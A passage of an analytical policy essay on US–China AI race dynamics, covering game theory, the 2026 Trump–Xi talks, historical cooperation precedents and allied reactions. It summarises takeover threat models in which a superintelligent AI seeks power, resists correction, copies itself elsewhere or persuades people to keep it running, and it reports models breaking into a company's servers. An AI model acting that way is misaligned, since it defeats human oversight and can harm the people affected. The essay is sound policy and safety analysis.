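If China races, however, the United States gets −D by restraining and 1 − D by racing. Racing is better by 1 no matter how large D is, because the disaster threatens both countries anyway. Above D = 2, mutual restraint and mutual racing are therefore both stable, which Katzke and Futerman call a trust dilemma. Convincing both governments that AI is extremely dangerous can make an agreement possible, but it cannot by itself end a race that has started.

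The choice depends on how likely each country thinks it is that the other will restrain. If that probability is p, restraint is the better bet when

p(D − 2) > 1 − p, or p > 1/(D − 1)

A country needs to be more than 50% confident when D is 3, more than 25% when D is 5, and more than 10% when D is 11. Governments can therefore tolerate more doubt about each other when the danger is greater.

Katzke and Futerman make the same point with different numbers. In their example, mutual restraint is worth 10, mutual racing 1, racing alone 2 and restraining alone 0, which gives a threshold of about 11%. The result depends heavily on their view that a lone racer gains almost nothing. If racing alone were worth 9, the threshold would rise to 50%.

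So far we have assumed that a second racer adds no danger. Suppose instead that it adds e to each country's expected loss, perhaps because the leader cuts its safety testing when someone is chasing it. Against a country that is already racing, restraint now gives −D and racing gives 1 − D − e. If e is above 1, restraint is better, so mutual racing is no longer stable. With D at 3 and e at 1.5, for example, restraint gives −3 and racing gives −3.5. If D is also above 2, restraint is the best choice whatever the other side does.

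Whether a second racer adds that much danger probably depends on the case. A laboratory with a comfortable lead might well slow down if its only competitor stopped. One that already neglects safety would be about as dangerous without competition, so its rival would gain little safety by holding back.

The game also assumes that both governments see the same danger. If the United States puts D at 1 and China puts it at 3, the United States will race whatever China does, so China's best response is to race too. One sceptical government can therefore start a race that the other did not want.

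### A danger to everyone

In 2023 many leading AI researchers signed a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. *The Problem* (2024), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California, goes much further and predicts an unprecedented catastrophe if anyone develops smarter-than-human AI this decade. On this view it hardly matters which country builds such a system, because nobody knows how to control it.

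Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) explain the reasoning behind this fear in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*. Training rewards an AI system for what it does, and developers cannot fully tell which goals produce its behaviour. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and without interference, so a very capable system might seek power and resist correction even if it had no ill will towards humans. They cite a 2023 survey of 2,778 experts in which 40% saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. Power-seeking AI would not necessarily cause a catastrophe, so the survey is weaker evidence for extinction than for loss of control.

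Other researchers think such fears project human motives onto machines. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, has argued this for years, and even Zhong Yan's commentary in China reports his view. A harder objection to answer is that the danger is real but depends on who builds the system. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that a country with a healthy lead could spend part of it on safety. If he is right, a careful American project could be safer than a hurried Chinese one, and fear of losing control would give Washington a reason to race.

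Rendall and colleagues reply that the plan works only if China lets the United States pull ahead without attacking and the American government really uses the time for safety. Those doubts are reasonable, but Aschenbrenner's argument implies that the common threat depends on ignorance of how to control superintelligence. If one country learned to control it reliably and kept the method secret, that country would no longer fear its own project, and its rival would have to fear dominance instead.

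### What leaders believe

Chinese official language changed noticeably in 2026. Qing Yuan's essay warns that the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that in an "intelligence explosion" AI might develop goals that conflict with human expectations and even threaten human survival. It argues that no single country can manage such risks. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), a LessWrong post, reports that Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) found that Chinese policymakers had been preparing for some of these risks before then.

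Two months earlier, however, China's foreign ministry had accused Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, of "fearmongering" when he proposed that companies and governments slow the development of the most capable models. Catherine Thorbecke's column *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026), in The Straits Times, argues that Beijing worries more about people using AI to tear society apart than about rogue machines. Many Chinese also find the doomsday warnings remote and Western. According to The Straits Times' *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026), they trust the state to impose controls, and Beijing might respond to a rogue system by switching it off and shutting down the internet.

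Rendall and colleagues consider it a mistake for a government to trust its ability to shut AI down, since a superintelligent system could copy itself elsewhere or persuade people to keep it running. This belief matters for cooperation even if it is wrong, because a government that holds it will worry more about foreign projects than its own and may demand restraint from other countries without offering any itself.

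American leaders are no more consistent. Donald Trump said in September that people who wanted to put brakes on AI were spreading a hoax, like those who warn about global warming (ChinaTechNews, *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts*, 2026). On 20 November, the day after meeting Xi in Shenzhen, he said that the two had agreed to "some joint guardrails". The only specific commitment his Treasury secretary mentioned was that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). That addresses mistakes in war but would do little about a civilian system that escaped control.

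Each side has reasons to doubt the other's sincerity. Qing Yuan's essay blames unilateral export controls for the loss of trust between great powers, so its warning is also an argument for easing American limits on chips. It does not call for slower development. Jacquesthibs notes that some readers may take it as the journal's own view and see no change of policy in it. Chinese sceptics can point out that a slowdown would preserve the lead of the American companies that propose it. State media called the proposal a "Cold War playbook", according to *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (2026), a newsletter from the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), an American think tank. Chatham House's *Is AI really getting out of control?* (2026) advises taking Anthropic's warning seriously without letting it entrench American laboratories or escalate the rivalry with Beijing.

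A warning can serve a government's interests and still be sincere. But warnings are easy to make, so a government would give better evidence of its belief by giving up something it wants, such as a planned data centre or a military use of AI. By the end of November 2026, neither Washington nor Beijing had agreed to slow anything down.

### Fear of AI against fear of the rival

Leaders can believe that AI is dangerous and still prefer that risk to defeat. In September, Trump rejected cooperation, arguing that the United States was far ahead: "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other."

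Katzke and Futerman give an example in which such a choice can be rational. Suppose the United States is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10% chance of losing control of it. It also sees a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence if the United States does not, and considers Chinese dominance as bad as human extinction. Building carries a 10% risk of the worst outcome and waiting carries 20%, so the United States builds.

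The conclusion depends on treating extinction and Chinese dominance as equally bad. If extinction is instead E times as bad, and China would also have a 10% chance of losing control, the expected harm is 0.1E from building and 0.2 × (0.1E + 0.9) from waiting. Waiting is then better when E is above 2.25. The example also assumes that building first removes the Chinese threat entirely and that rushing does not raise America's own 10% risk, and both assumptions favour racing.

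People have disagreed sharply about this comparison before. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning that officials might reason as some did in the Cold War, when "Better dead than Red" meant that nuclear war was preferable to communist rule. The physicist Arthur Compton took the opposite view. Some scientists had considered whether the first atomic bomb test might ignite the atmosphere, and Compton later said he would rather have accepted Nazi slavery than risk ending humanity. Few leaders have to state their own ratio, and those who face election may find it easier to promise victory.

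The evidence on China is more encouraging, but the reason for this may not last. Rendall and colleagues think that China does not obviously behave as if it were racing to superintelligence, and that the idea of a race comes mostly from Americans, including companies that would benefit from it. Jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese AI companies take human-level AI seriously but have not yet embraced the idea of systems far beyond it. If so, some of China's restraint comes from doubt about superintelligence. Persuading Chinese leaders that superintelligence is possible would make them more afraid of losing control of it, but also more afraid that the United States would build it first.

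### What joint action could achieve

Since the United States and China have most of the world's AI computing power, an agreement between them would cover most projects able to build the most advanced systems. It could also make the projects that continued safer. Rendall and colleagues argue that no state benefits if a rival loses control of superintelligence, which gives each a reason to share safety methods. During the Cold War, the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, devices that prevent unauthorised people from using a nuclear weapon.

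The main difficulty is that restraint by two countries does not stop the rest of the world. Better algorithms may eventually allow others to build dangerous systems on ordinary hardware, and the least careful developer could then decide the outcome. A 2020 study counted 72 research programmes on general AI in 37 countries, though most had far fewer resources than today's leading companies.

In the game, everyone else's projects would still cause some expected loss r under mutual restraint. Each country then gets 3 − r from restraint and 5 − D from racing alone, so restraint is stable only if D − r is above 2. If the two countries think an agreement would cut the expected loss only from 4 to 3, neither gains by keeping it, although both regard the danger as very large. Governments that accept the common threat could therefore still reject a bilateral pause as useless. The same calculation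 could also persuade them to bring in other countries quickly.

Qing Yuan suggests starting with less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings, public health monitoring and disaster relief, and building trust from there. Such limited proposals are easier to accept and may help diplomats get to know one another, but they will not make a superintelligent system easier to control. Greminger (2026), in *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe*, supports a global compact that addresses the danger more directly, with shared definitions of extreme risk, minimum safeguards and joint responses. Its effect would depend on whether the minimum safeguards were strict enough to change what the leading laboratories do.

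### Trusting the other side

Katzke and Futerman argue that the last premise is less demanding than it looks. A country in a trust dilemma wants to restrain itself if the other does, so it needs only reasonable confidence in the other's restraint, not certainty. A project to build superintelligence would also need very large data centres, which foreign intelligence agencies could notice. AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America’s National Security* (2025), a shorter version of their argument, concludes that the worse a race would be, the more imperfect the checks both sides can tolerate.

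This works only if each government believes that the other also sees a trust dilemma. If Chinese officials think that Washington is still in the prisoner's dilemma, where racing is always best, they will expect it to cheat whenever it can. Trump's public statements give them good reason to think so. He told reporters in September that the United States would not slow down, and said after that month's summit that he still intended to outpace China. A Chinese leader who believed him would put p close to zero, and no realistic value of D would then make restraint the better choice.

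Checks on data centres would also miss part of the problem. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, and that researchers' measurements of its abilities are imprecise. A country might stop building data centres but keep improving its algorithms, so foreign inspectors could truthfully report that it was complying while its models became more dangerous.

### Rival groups at a summer camp

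In 1954 the psychologist Muzafer Sherif and his colleagues ran a famous experiment on rivals with a shared problem. They took 22 boys, aged about 11, who did not know one another, to a camp at Robbers Cave State Park in Oklahoma. For about a week the researchers kept the boys in two separate groups, which named themselves the Rattlers and the Eagles. They then set the groups against each other in a tournament with prizes. The boys burned each other's flags, raided each other's cabins and got into fights.

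Shared meals and films did not help, and the boys threw food at the meals. The researchers then created problems that neither group could solve alone. They interrupted the camp's water supply, offered a film that the groups could afford only by pooling their money, and arranged for a truck to break down so that everyone had to pull it. Hostility faded over several such tasks. The share of Rattlers' friend choices that were Eagles rose from about 6% to 36%, and the share of Eagles' choices that were Rattlers rose from about 8% to 23%.

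The result supports the idea that a shared problem can reduce hostility between groups when contact alone does not. But the researchers had created the quarrel only days earlier, and the boys came from very similar backgrounds. The boys could also see that the water had stopped, and had nothing to gain from leaving it off. A government that hopes to dominate through AI is in a very different position. The study also had only one pair of groups, and Sherif's team had abandoned a similar study the year before when the boys did not turn against each other as planned.

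In an earlier camp experiment in 1949, Sherif tried uniting two hostile groups against a visiting softball team. It helped for a while, but he disliked the method because it reduced one conflict by widening another. An AI system that escaped control could avoid this drawback, since rivals can unite against it without threatening another country. Uniting against "rogue states" that might misuse AI would have the same drawback.

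### When nobody knows where the danger begins

In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg (2012) ran an experiment in which groups faced a shared danger with real money at stake. They divided 400 students in Germany into groups of ten. Each player had 20 chips and could contribute any number to a common effort, the first ten cheaply and the rest for €1 each. If the group contributed at least 150 chips, it avoided a catastrophe that would cost every player €15. Players could propose a group target and pledge contributions before they decided, but the pledges were not binding.

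Most groups that knew the threshold reached it. Uncertainty about the loss, which could be anywhere from €10 to €20, had little effect on cooperation. But when the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200 chips, cooperation collapsed and catastrophe became very likely.

If a player knows that the group is one chip short of 150, buying that chip saves the player €15. If the threshold could be anywhere between 100 and 200, an extra chip in that range reduces the chance of catastrophe by only one percentage point. That reduction is worth 15 cents to the player who pays €1 for the chip, but €1.50 to the ten players together. An unknown threshold therefore brings back the prisoner's dilemma. In a 2014 follow-up study, Barrett and Dannenberg found that cooperation survived only when the range of possible thresholds was narrow.

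Advanced AI looks much more like the uncertain case. Nobody knows how capable a system has to be before its developers lose control, and each developer can dismiss the risk its new model adds as small. If the experiment carries over, research showing where the danger begins would do more for cooperation than further argument about whether the result would be terrible or fatal to humanity. A warning sign agreed by both governments, such as a specific ability they consider too dangerous, might substitute for knowing that point.

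The experiment was about climate change, however, and its players were equals who made one decision for modest sums. None could gain power over the others by holding back. The results therefore probably overstate how readily rivals would cooperate. On the other hand, AI has only two leading states, and they can watch each other's behaviour over years. Both conditions usually make cooperation easier than it was for ten strangers in a laboratory.

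### The COVID-19 pandemic

Greminger writes that a shared perception of threat may be enough to get strategic rivals to negotiate, and he cites infectious disease as one precedent. The COVID-19 pandemic is the hardest recent test of that claim, because the virus killed people in both countries and their leaders knew it. The World Health Organization estimated that the pandemic caused nearly 15 million excess deaths worldwide in 2020 and 2021.

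There was some cooperation at first. A team led by the Chinese virologist Zhang Yongzhen published the virus's genome on 11 January 2020, which let scientists abroad start designing vaccines. But the authorities closed his laboratory the next day. Trump praised Xi's efforts that month, and in February the US government helped ship almost 18 tons of donated medical supplies to China. Beijing, however, did not accept early American offers to send experts, and let in only a few Americans with a WHO mission in mid-February.

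By March the two governments were blaming each other. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman suggested that the US Army might have brought the virus to Wuhan, and Trump began calling it the "Chinese virus". In a phone call late that month the two leaders promised to work together, but in April Trump suspended American funding for the WHO, which he accused of favouring China. The UN Security Council did not endorse a worldwide ceasefire until July, largely because Washington and Beijing disagreed over whether to mention the WHO. Reuters later reported that the US military had run a secret campaign to discredit a Chinese vaccine in the Philippines.

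Both governments recognised the common danger, but they seem to have feared blame more, and each could reduce its own share by pointing at the other. Each could also do a good deal to protect itself alone, by closing borders or developing its own vaccines. No country could protect itself alone from a superintelligent system that had spread across the world's networks, so AI gives governments a stronger reason to cooperate. But AI could also cause worse quarrels over blame, since an escaped system would come from an identifiable laboratory.

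Relations had deteriorated before the virus appeared. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had cut its staff in China from about 47 people to 14 in the preceding years, according to Reuters, so fewer colleagues knew and trusted one another when the outbreak began. Governments that wait for an AI emergency before setting up working contacts could be in the same position.

Smallpox eradication is the best counterexample. The Soviet Union proposed a worldwide programme in 1958 and donated more than a billion doses of vaccine, and an American, Donald Henderson, led the WHO's intensified effort from 1966. The last natural case occurred in 1977, while the two countries still had thousands of nuclear weapons aimed at each other. Neither had to give up a military advantage, and eradication saved each the cost of protecting its population.

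Sharing basic methods for keeping AI systems under control would be the closest equivalent, because each country would be safer if the other used them. It would be riskier than giving away vaccine, since techniques that make a model follow instructions also make it more useful to an army. An agreement to slow down would require rivals to give up far more, and they did not give up that much in either the smallpox programme or the response to COVID-19.

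## A US–China agreement and its effect on their allies

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met three times between May and November 2026, and AI came up every time. They did not agree to limit dangerous systems, but the meetings are the best evidence so far of how far the two leading AI powers will cooperate. Even modest cooperation between them can worry their allies. In the 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union settled between themselves most of the rules on who could have nuclear weapons, and West Germany had to accept the result.

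### What the two governments agreed

At the Beijing summit in May, Trump and Xi agreed that their governments would hold talks on AI (Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). The previous official AI dialogue had taken place two years earlier, under Joe Biden (Xiao's *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, 2026). The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the new talks would aim to keep powerful models away from non-state actors, such as criminals and terrorists, and could begin within four to eight weeks. China wanted technical rather than political discussions, according to Quartz (2026). The first session took four months to arrange, and the two sides held it as part of their regular trade negotiations (Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026).

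During Xi's state visit to Washington in late September, the two governments agreed to continue their dialogue on AI and to set up a channel for telling each other about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official versions, which differ slightly. The White House used "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, and promised the next exchange "by November", while the Chinese government used "AI" and promised the exchange "in November".

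Unlike the hotline between Washington and Moscow, to which some commentators compared it, the incident channel needs a definition of an incident. Leaders could use the hotline for anything they thought urgent. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, points out that nobody had explained which events would qualify or what each side would have to disclose. In *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a preview of the November talks, the Chinese state-media account 玉渊谭天 listed the same gaps. The two governments still had to decide what counts as a major risk, how quickly to report an incident, what information to share and what happens if one side stays silent. Until they do, either could keep its promise without reporting anything. It is unclear, for example, whether the United States would have had to report it when two OpenAI models broke into an American company's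 servers in July.

The third commitment came from Shenzhen, where Trump and Xi agreed that humans should take part in military decisions that use AI. The public account of it comes mainly from Bessent. AsiaOne reported that he first told CNBC it covered "any military decisions", and then that no "major military operation" should start without human involvement. The second version is much weaker, because an officer could approve an operation and leave the choice of every target to a machine.

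Biden and Xi agreed in 2024 that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The newsletter aisafetychina describes a proposal by Sun Chenghao, a scholar at Tsinghua University, to build on that understanding, partly by bringing in other nuclear powers. The Shenzhen agreement instead extends the 2024 understanding to other weapons. The new agreement will be hard to verify, because outsiders can't tell whether a person weighed the evidence or pressed a button after a second's thought.

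### The November session and the Miami summit

It is doubtful that the promised November session took place. On 10 November Bessent said that the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue and that he expected the two sides to compare methods of testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). The same day the secretary of state, Marco Rubio, said there had been technical conversations but "we don't have anything to announce" (IANS's *US-China AI talks still unfinished, says Rubio* (2026)). After the summit Wendy Cutler, a former US trade negotiator, said it was unclear whether the dialogue's officials had met in Shenzhen. A caption in Gilad Abiri's column for Caixin on 24 November still described the session as planned for that month. The conversations Rubio mentioned might satisfy the American promise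 of an exchange "by November", but would hardly satisfy the Chinese promise.

Trump and Xi are next due to meet in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. They are expected to settle tariff cuts on about $30 billion of goods in each direction and decide whether to extend their trade truce, which expires on 10 January. Rubio expects AI to come up too, but the pending decisions concern trade.

### What they refused or left out

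Stanciuc (2026) reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that the two governments kept chip export controls out of their September talks on AI. The American rule on Chinese companies' remote use of chips then took effect on the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. Bessent said that the most advanced Nvidia chip China could buy under licence was still the second-tier H200, and that Chinese firms had ordered few because they were building up domestic suppliers.

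Trump has also resisted wider rules. In September 2025 his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected any attempt by international bodies to control AI centrally. A year later Trump agreed to the incident channel but said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. China wants more governments to have a voice, and the state-media preview listed this as one of three directions for the talks. The United States is therefore willing to exchange information with its main rival but rejects the kind of forum where its allies and all other countries would have a vote.

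### A realignment or a pause?

In May the columnist Thomas Friedman compared the coming Beijing summit with Richard Nixon's 1972 meeting with Mao Zedong. In his column, published in the Oman Observer as *US, China have a common foe. It's not the USSR* (2026), he argued that the new enemy was disorder. He thought AI could let "two guys in a cave with a laptop" attack any country's power or water supply, and that only the United States and China acting together could stop them.

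Judged by the three conditions for a sudden realignment, the summits fall short:

- **A change of main partner or opponent.** Neither country has changed either. Bessent called the American technological lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that hackers were already using, so he saw China as a source of the danger that Friedman expects the two countries to fight together.
- **A central issue.** The rule on military decisions concerns one, since it could affect how a war starts. The agreements did nothing to widen China's access to advanced AI.
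- **Speed.** The two governments went from agreeing to talk to setting up an incident channel in about four months, which is quick for diplomacy. But no ally lost anything that it would need time to replace.

Friedman's supporters could answer that the 1972 summit would have failed this test too, because the United States did not end its treaty with Taiwan until years later. On this view, the early signs of a realignment are concessions and regular contact. Dan Wang of the Eurasia Group, a consultancy, thinks China has already gained from the American position on Taiwan and from looser technology restrictions. Analysts quoted in The News International's *Was AI the real breakthrough at Xi-Trump summit?* (2026) thought the AI channel might matter more than the tariff truce. Others told CBS News (*Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026) that the new working groups could stop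 disputes from escalating.

Other analysts see only a pause. Heritage Foundation's *Predictability Without Breakthrough* (2026) concluded after the May summit that strategic competition "remains unchanged". Beijing and Washington both adopted the phrase "strategic stability", but Liu's *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* (2026) compared their statements and found that they meant different things by it. The White House presented a list of deals, while Beijing presented a doctrine for the whole relationship. In AsiaOne's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026), former Chinese diplomat Shen Weizhong said that China now carries out its promises step by step so that it can hold some back if Washington gets tougher.

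The evidence favours a pause in US–China rivalry over a realignment. In 1972 a large Soviet army stood on China's border, and the United States could help by changing Moscow's view of the risks. Hackers and terrorists give China much less reason to rely on the United States, since China can improve its own defences and police its own networks. The two countries can also cooperate against criminals without changing their views of each other, as many rivals have done. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, called the relationship a "fragile rapprochement", which seems about right. Friedman's comparison with 1972 would be much stronger if Washington loosened chip controls in return for Chinese limits on AI, or if the two governments began enforcing limits on third countries.

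### Abandonment and entrapment

Allies may start to worry long before a realignment happens. In *The Security Dilemma in Alliance Politics* (1984), the American political scientist Glenn Snyder argued that this is because every ally has two fears. One is abandonment, in which its partner leaves, changes sides or fails to help when it matters. The other is entrapment, in which its partner drags it into a conflict over interests it does not share.

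An ally that fears abandonment can show more loyalty, for example by backing its partner in every dispute. This makes the partner more likely to stay, but it also ties the ally to the partner's quarrels and may encourage the partner to take risks. If the ally fears being drawn into those quarrels (entrapment), it can keep its distance, but its partner may then decide it is not worth defending. Snyder thought the balance between these risks depends mainly on how much each side needs the other, how explicit their promises are, how far their interests overlap and how they have behaved before.

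An ally's fears of being abandoned and of being dragged into a conflict both depend partly on how its partner deals with an enemy. If the United States confronts China, its allies can feel more certain of American support but have more reason to fear a war or a trade embargo. If it settles with China, the risk of being dragged in falls and the risk of abandonment rises.

Suppose that a settlement reduces an ally's chance of entrapment by e and increases its chance of abandonment by a. If entrapment would cost the ally E and abandonment would cost it A, the ally gains from the settlement when

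e · E > a · A

If an agreement lowers an ally's chance of entrapment from 20% to 10% but raises its chance of abandonment from 5% to 10%, the ally gains as long as abandonment would harm it less than twice as much as entrapment. Allies can therefore react differently to the same agreement, depending on how much harm they expect from each outcome.

For American allies, entrapment in AI usually means having to enforce American export controls and then suffering Chinese retaliation. Abandonment could mean losing access to American chips and models, or facing an AI-equipped Chinese military without American help. It could also be less obvious, with Washington and Beijing agreeing on limits that keep their own companies ahead and expecting everyone else to respect them.

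### How Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and Europe might react

The Shenzhen summit showed allies what abandonment might look like. Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin sat at a round table with Xi in the middle, and Xi reminded the others that their countries had fought on the same side in the Second World War. ABC News' *Xi projects China's global influence after hosting Trump and Putin at APEC* (2026) quotes Rush Doshi, a former White House official, who wrote that the meeting unsettled American allies because it suggested that Washington would put the other great powers first. The three leaders' joint "Declaration Toward Peace" contained few commitments and nothing on AI, so the allies had more reason to worry about the format than the contents. There is little direct evidence of how allied governments see the AI talks, so their behaviour in earlier disputes is a better guide.

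Japan has the most reason to fear abandonment because it is close to China and relies on American protection. In November 2025 its prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, said that a Chinese attack on Taiwan could threaten Japan's survival, a situation that might allow Japan to use force. China told its citizens not to travel to Japan and stopped buying Japanese seafood. After speaking to Xi, Trump phoned Takaichi. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that he advised her not to provoke Beijing over Taiwan, which the Japanese government denied. Takaichi did not withdraw her statement, and Tokyo kept stressing its closeness to Washington. Snyder's theory predicts this response from an ally with no other protector. An AI settlement would probably also lead Japan to stress its closeness to Washington, and to spend more on its own defences.

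Both fears are strong in South Korea. Samsung and SK Hynix have large memory-chip factories in China that need American equipment. In August 2025 Washington announced that it would end their standing permission to import it, and later replaced it with yearly approvals. Seoul would welcome a US–China deal that eased these controls. But South Koreans remember June 2018, when Trump met the North Korean leader, Kim Jong Un, and announced that he would suspend military exercises with South Korea. The South Korean defence ministry had to ask what he meant. Seoul would probably support limits on AI as long as the United States did not give up troops or exercises in exchange.

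Taiwan has the least to gain from an agreement. It can hardly be dragged into a war about itself, so in the formula above e is close to zero, but it could lose its independence if abandoned. At the Shenzhen summit, Xi again pressed Trump to "keep doing the right thing" on Taiwan. Even an agreement purely about AI could hurt the island. If a limit on training reduced demand for advanced chips, Taiwan's factories would matter less to the United States, which would weaken one American reason for defending it. In November 2025, two days after Trump's call with Xi, President Lai Ching-te proposed about $40 billion in extra defence spending over eight years. The call does not explain the proposal, because his government had been preparing it for some time.

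On China, most European governments fear being drawn into American disputes more than being abandoned by the United States. In autumn 2025 the Dutch government took control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker in the Netherlands, after American officials pressed for changes in its management. China blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese factory, European carmakers ran short of basic chips, and the Dutch minister suspended his order within weeks. A calmer US–China relationship would spare Europe further episodes like this.

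Europe's fear of abandonment is mostly about Russia. In November 2025, an American peace plan for Ukraine became public after American and Russian envoys had worked on it without European governments. The Europeans wrote their own version within days. A year later, the Associated Press's *APEC serves as a backdrop as big power politics eclipse talk* (2026) listed the conflict in Ukraine among the expected subjects of the three-way meeting, which included no European ally. European leaders who saw AI talks as another case of being excluded might resist even limits they would otherwise support.

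China has fewer allies to reassure. Its only mutual defence treaty is with North Korea. Russia is a close partner that depends heavily on Chinese electronics because of Western sanctions, so Putin would have good reason to fear a US–China agreement that slowed the flow of chips to third countries. His place at the Shenzhen meeting may have reassured him, but it gave him no part in the AI dialogue.

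### West Germany and the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The closest precedent is the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which the United States and the Soviet Union drafted together while they were on opposite sides of the Vietnam War. West Germany had promised in 1954 not to make nuclear weapons on its territory in return for joining NATO. By 1960 the Soviet Union could strike American cities with missiles, and German leaders wondered whether a US president would risk New York to save Hamburg. Unlike Britain and France, West Germany had no nuclear weapons of its own, although thousands of American warheads were stationed there.

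American officials worried that West Germany would eventually want a bomb too. In December 1960 they proposed a multilateral force, a nuclear fleet that NATO members would own and run together. By 1963 they planned to put 200 Polaris missiles on 25 surface ships with crews drawn from several NATO countries, while Washington kept a veto over firing them. West Germany was the keenest European supporter and was ready to pay around 40% of the cost. The US Navy tested the idea by putting a mixed crew on one of its destroyers.

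France opposed the force, Britain was unenthusiastic, and many members of Congress disliked it. In December 1964 President Lyndon Johnson stopped pressing the allies to accept it. The Soviet Union, which had lost more than 20 million people in the war with Germany, said it would not sign a non-proliferation treaty that allowed Germany any share in nuclear weapons.

The United States and the Soviet Union published rival drafts of the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1965. The American draft left room for a joint NATO nuclear force, while the Soviet draft would have barred West Germany from any share in owning or controlling nuclear weapons. The two governments broke the deadlock in late 1966. The United States accepted wording that forbids nuclear states to transfer the weapons, or control over them, "to any recipient whatsoever", including alliances. The Soviet Union stopped objecting to the American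 warheads already in Europe, because they stayed in American custody. Washington told its allies that the treaty allowed anything it did not forbid, and showed this interpretation to Soviet officials, who did not challenge it.

The plan for the fleet was close to dead by the end of 1964 because it lacked support within NATO, and in 1966 Washington gave up the option of reviving it. Saying that the United States sacrificed the fleet for the treaty is therefore a little misleading.

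West Germany lost that possibility, and with it any realistic hope of sharing ownership of nuclear weapons. It also had to accept a permanently lower rank than Britain and France, because the treaty recognised as nuclear powers only states that had tested a device before 1967. Chancellor Kurt Georg Kiesinger complained of "atomic complicity" between the superpowers, and the finance minister, Franz Josef Strauss, called the treaty a new Versailles. German companies feared that foreign inspectors would steal their reactor secrets.

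The United States and its negotiating partners made several offers in return:

- NATO created a Nuclear Planning Group in December 1966, in which West Germany had a permanent seat and could help decide how the alliance would use American weapons.
- American warheads stayed in West Germany, and German aircraft would deliver some of them in a war if the US president released them.
- The treaty protected civilian nuclear research and trade. Johnson also offered to open American civilian plants to international inspection, so that German firms would not be at a disadvantage.
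- The treaty would run for 25 years, after which its members would decide whether to extend it. The first drafts had no end date.

West Germany signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in November 1969, soon after Willy Brandt became chancellor, but did not ratify it until 1975. It stayed in NATO. Brandt made his own agreement with Moscow in 1970, but he had wanted better relations with the East for years, so the treaty probably did little to cause that agreement.

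Two Asian allies reacted more sharply when the United States seemed to be leaving. Nixon withdrew about 20,000 troops from South Korea by 1971, and President Park Chung-hee began a secret nuclear weapons programme. Taiwan also pursued the technology. American pressure ended both efforts, though Taiwan resumed its work in the 1980s before finally stopping. This fits Snyder's theory well, because West Germany could complain but stay in the alliance while American soldiers and warheads were still there, whereas South Korea and Taiwan doubted that their protection would last.

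### Where the comparison with AI fails

West Germany had never had nuclear weapons when it agreed to forgo them. French, Korean and Japanese companies already build and sell AI models, and they would immediately lose business under a limit that froze them below the American and Chinese level. A nuclear treaty could also promise its members reactors while denying them bombs. AI has no such dividing line between civilian and military use, because the same model can serve a bank and an army.

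Governments that wanted to repeat the nuclear bargain for AI would also struggle to decide which countries belong in which group. A nuclear test is easy to notice, so the Non-Proliferation Treaty could sort countries by whether they had tested before a set date. AI capability increases gradually, and researchers measure it badly. The weights of strong Chinese models are often free to download, so the United States and China could not keep the technology to themselves the way the nuclear powers tried to.

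The aims differ as well. The Non-Proliferation Treaty mainly restricted countries without nuclear weapons, and only vaguely committed the nuclear powers to negotiate disarmament. Bessent's goal of keeping powerful models from non-state actors follows the same logic, and may be the easiest for Washington and Beijing to agree on. But the danger of losing control of AI comes largely from American and Chinese laboratories. A treaty that only stopped others from catching up would do little to reduce that danger, and allies would be right to suspect that the two countries were protecting their lead.

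Allies have more bargaining power now than in the 1960s, when the superpowers needed West Germany's signature but could build their weapons without its help. Any limit on AI that works through chips would need the cooperation of the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, whose companies make the machines, materials and chips that would have to be counted or withheld. In return, they could ask for concessions such as guaranteed access to American models or advance notice of each negotiating position.

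Consulting allies would be the easiest equivalent of the Nuclear Planning Group, and the American government could start before its dialogue with China has produced anything to share. It would have to move fast. West Germany had more than two years between the superpowers' private compromise on the Non-Proliferation Treaty and its own signing, and it used that time to win changes. Between one summit and the next in 2026, the United States and China went from agreeing to talk about AI to announcing an incident channel.

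## How AI firms change partners and sides

Companies own most of the chips, data centres and models that governments bargain over, and they have partners and rivals of their own. Four questions usually reveal a firm's alignment:

- Whose chips and cloud services does the firm use?
- Who funds it?
- Which governments does it serve?
- Which governments or customers does it refuse?

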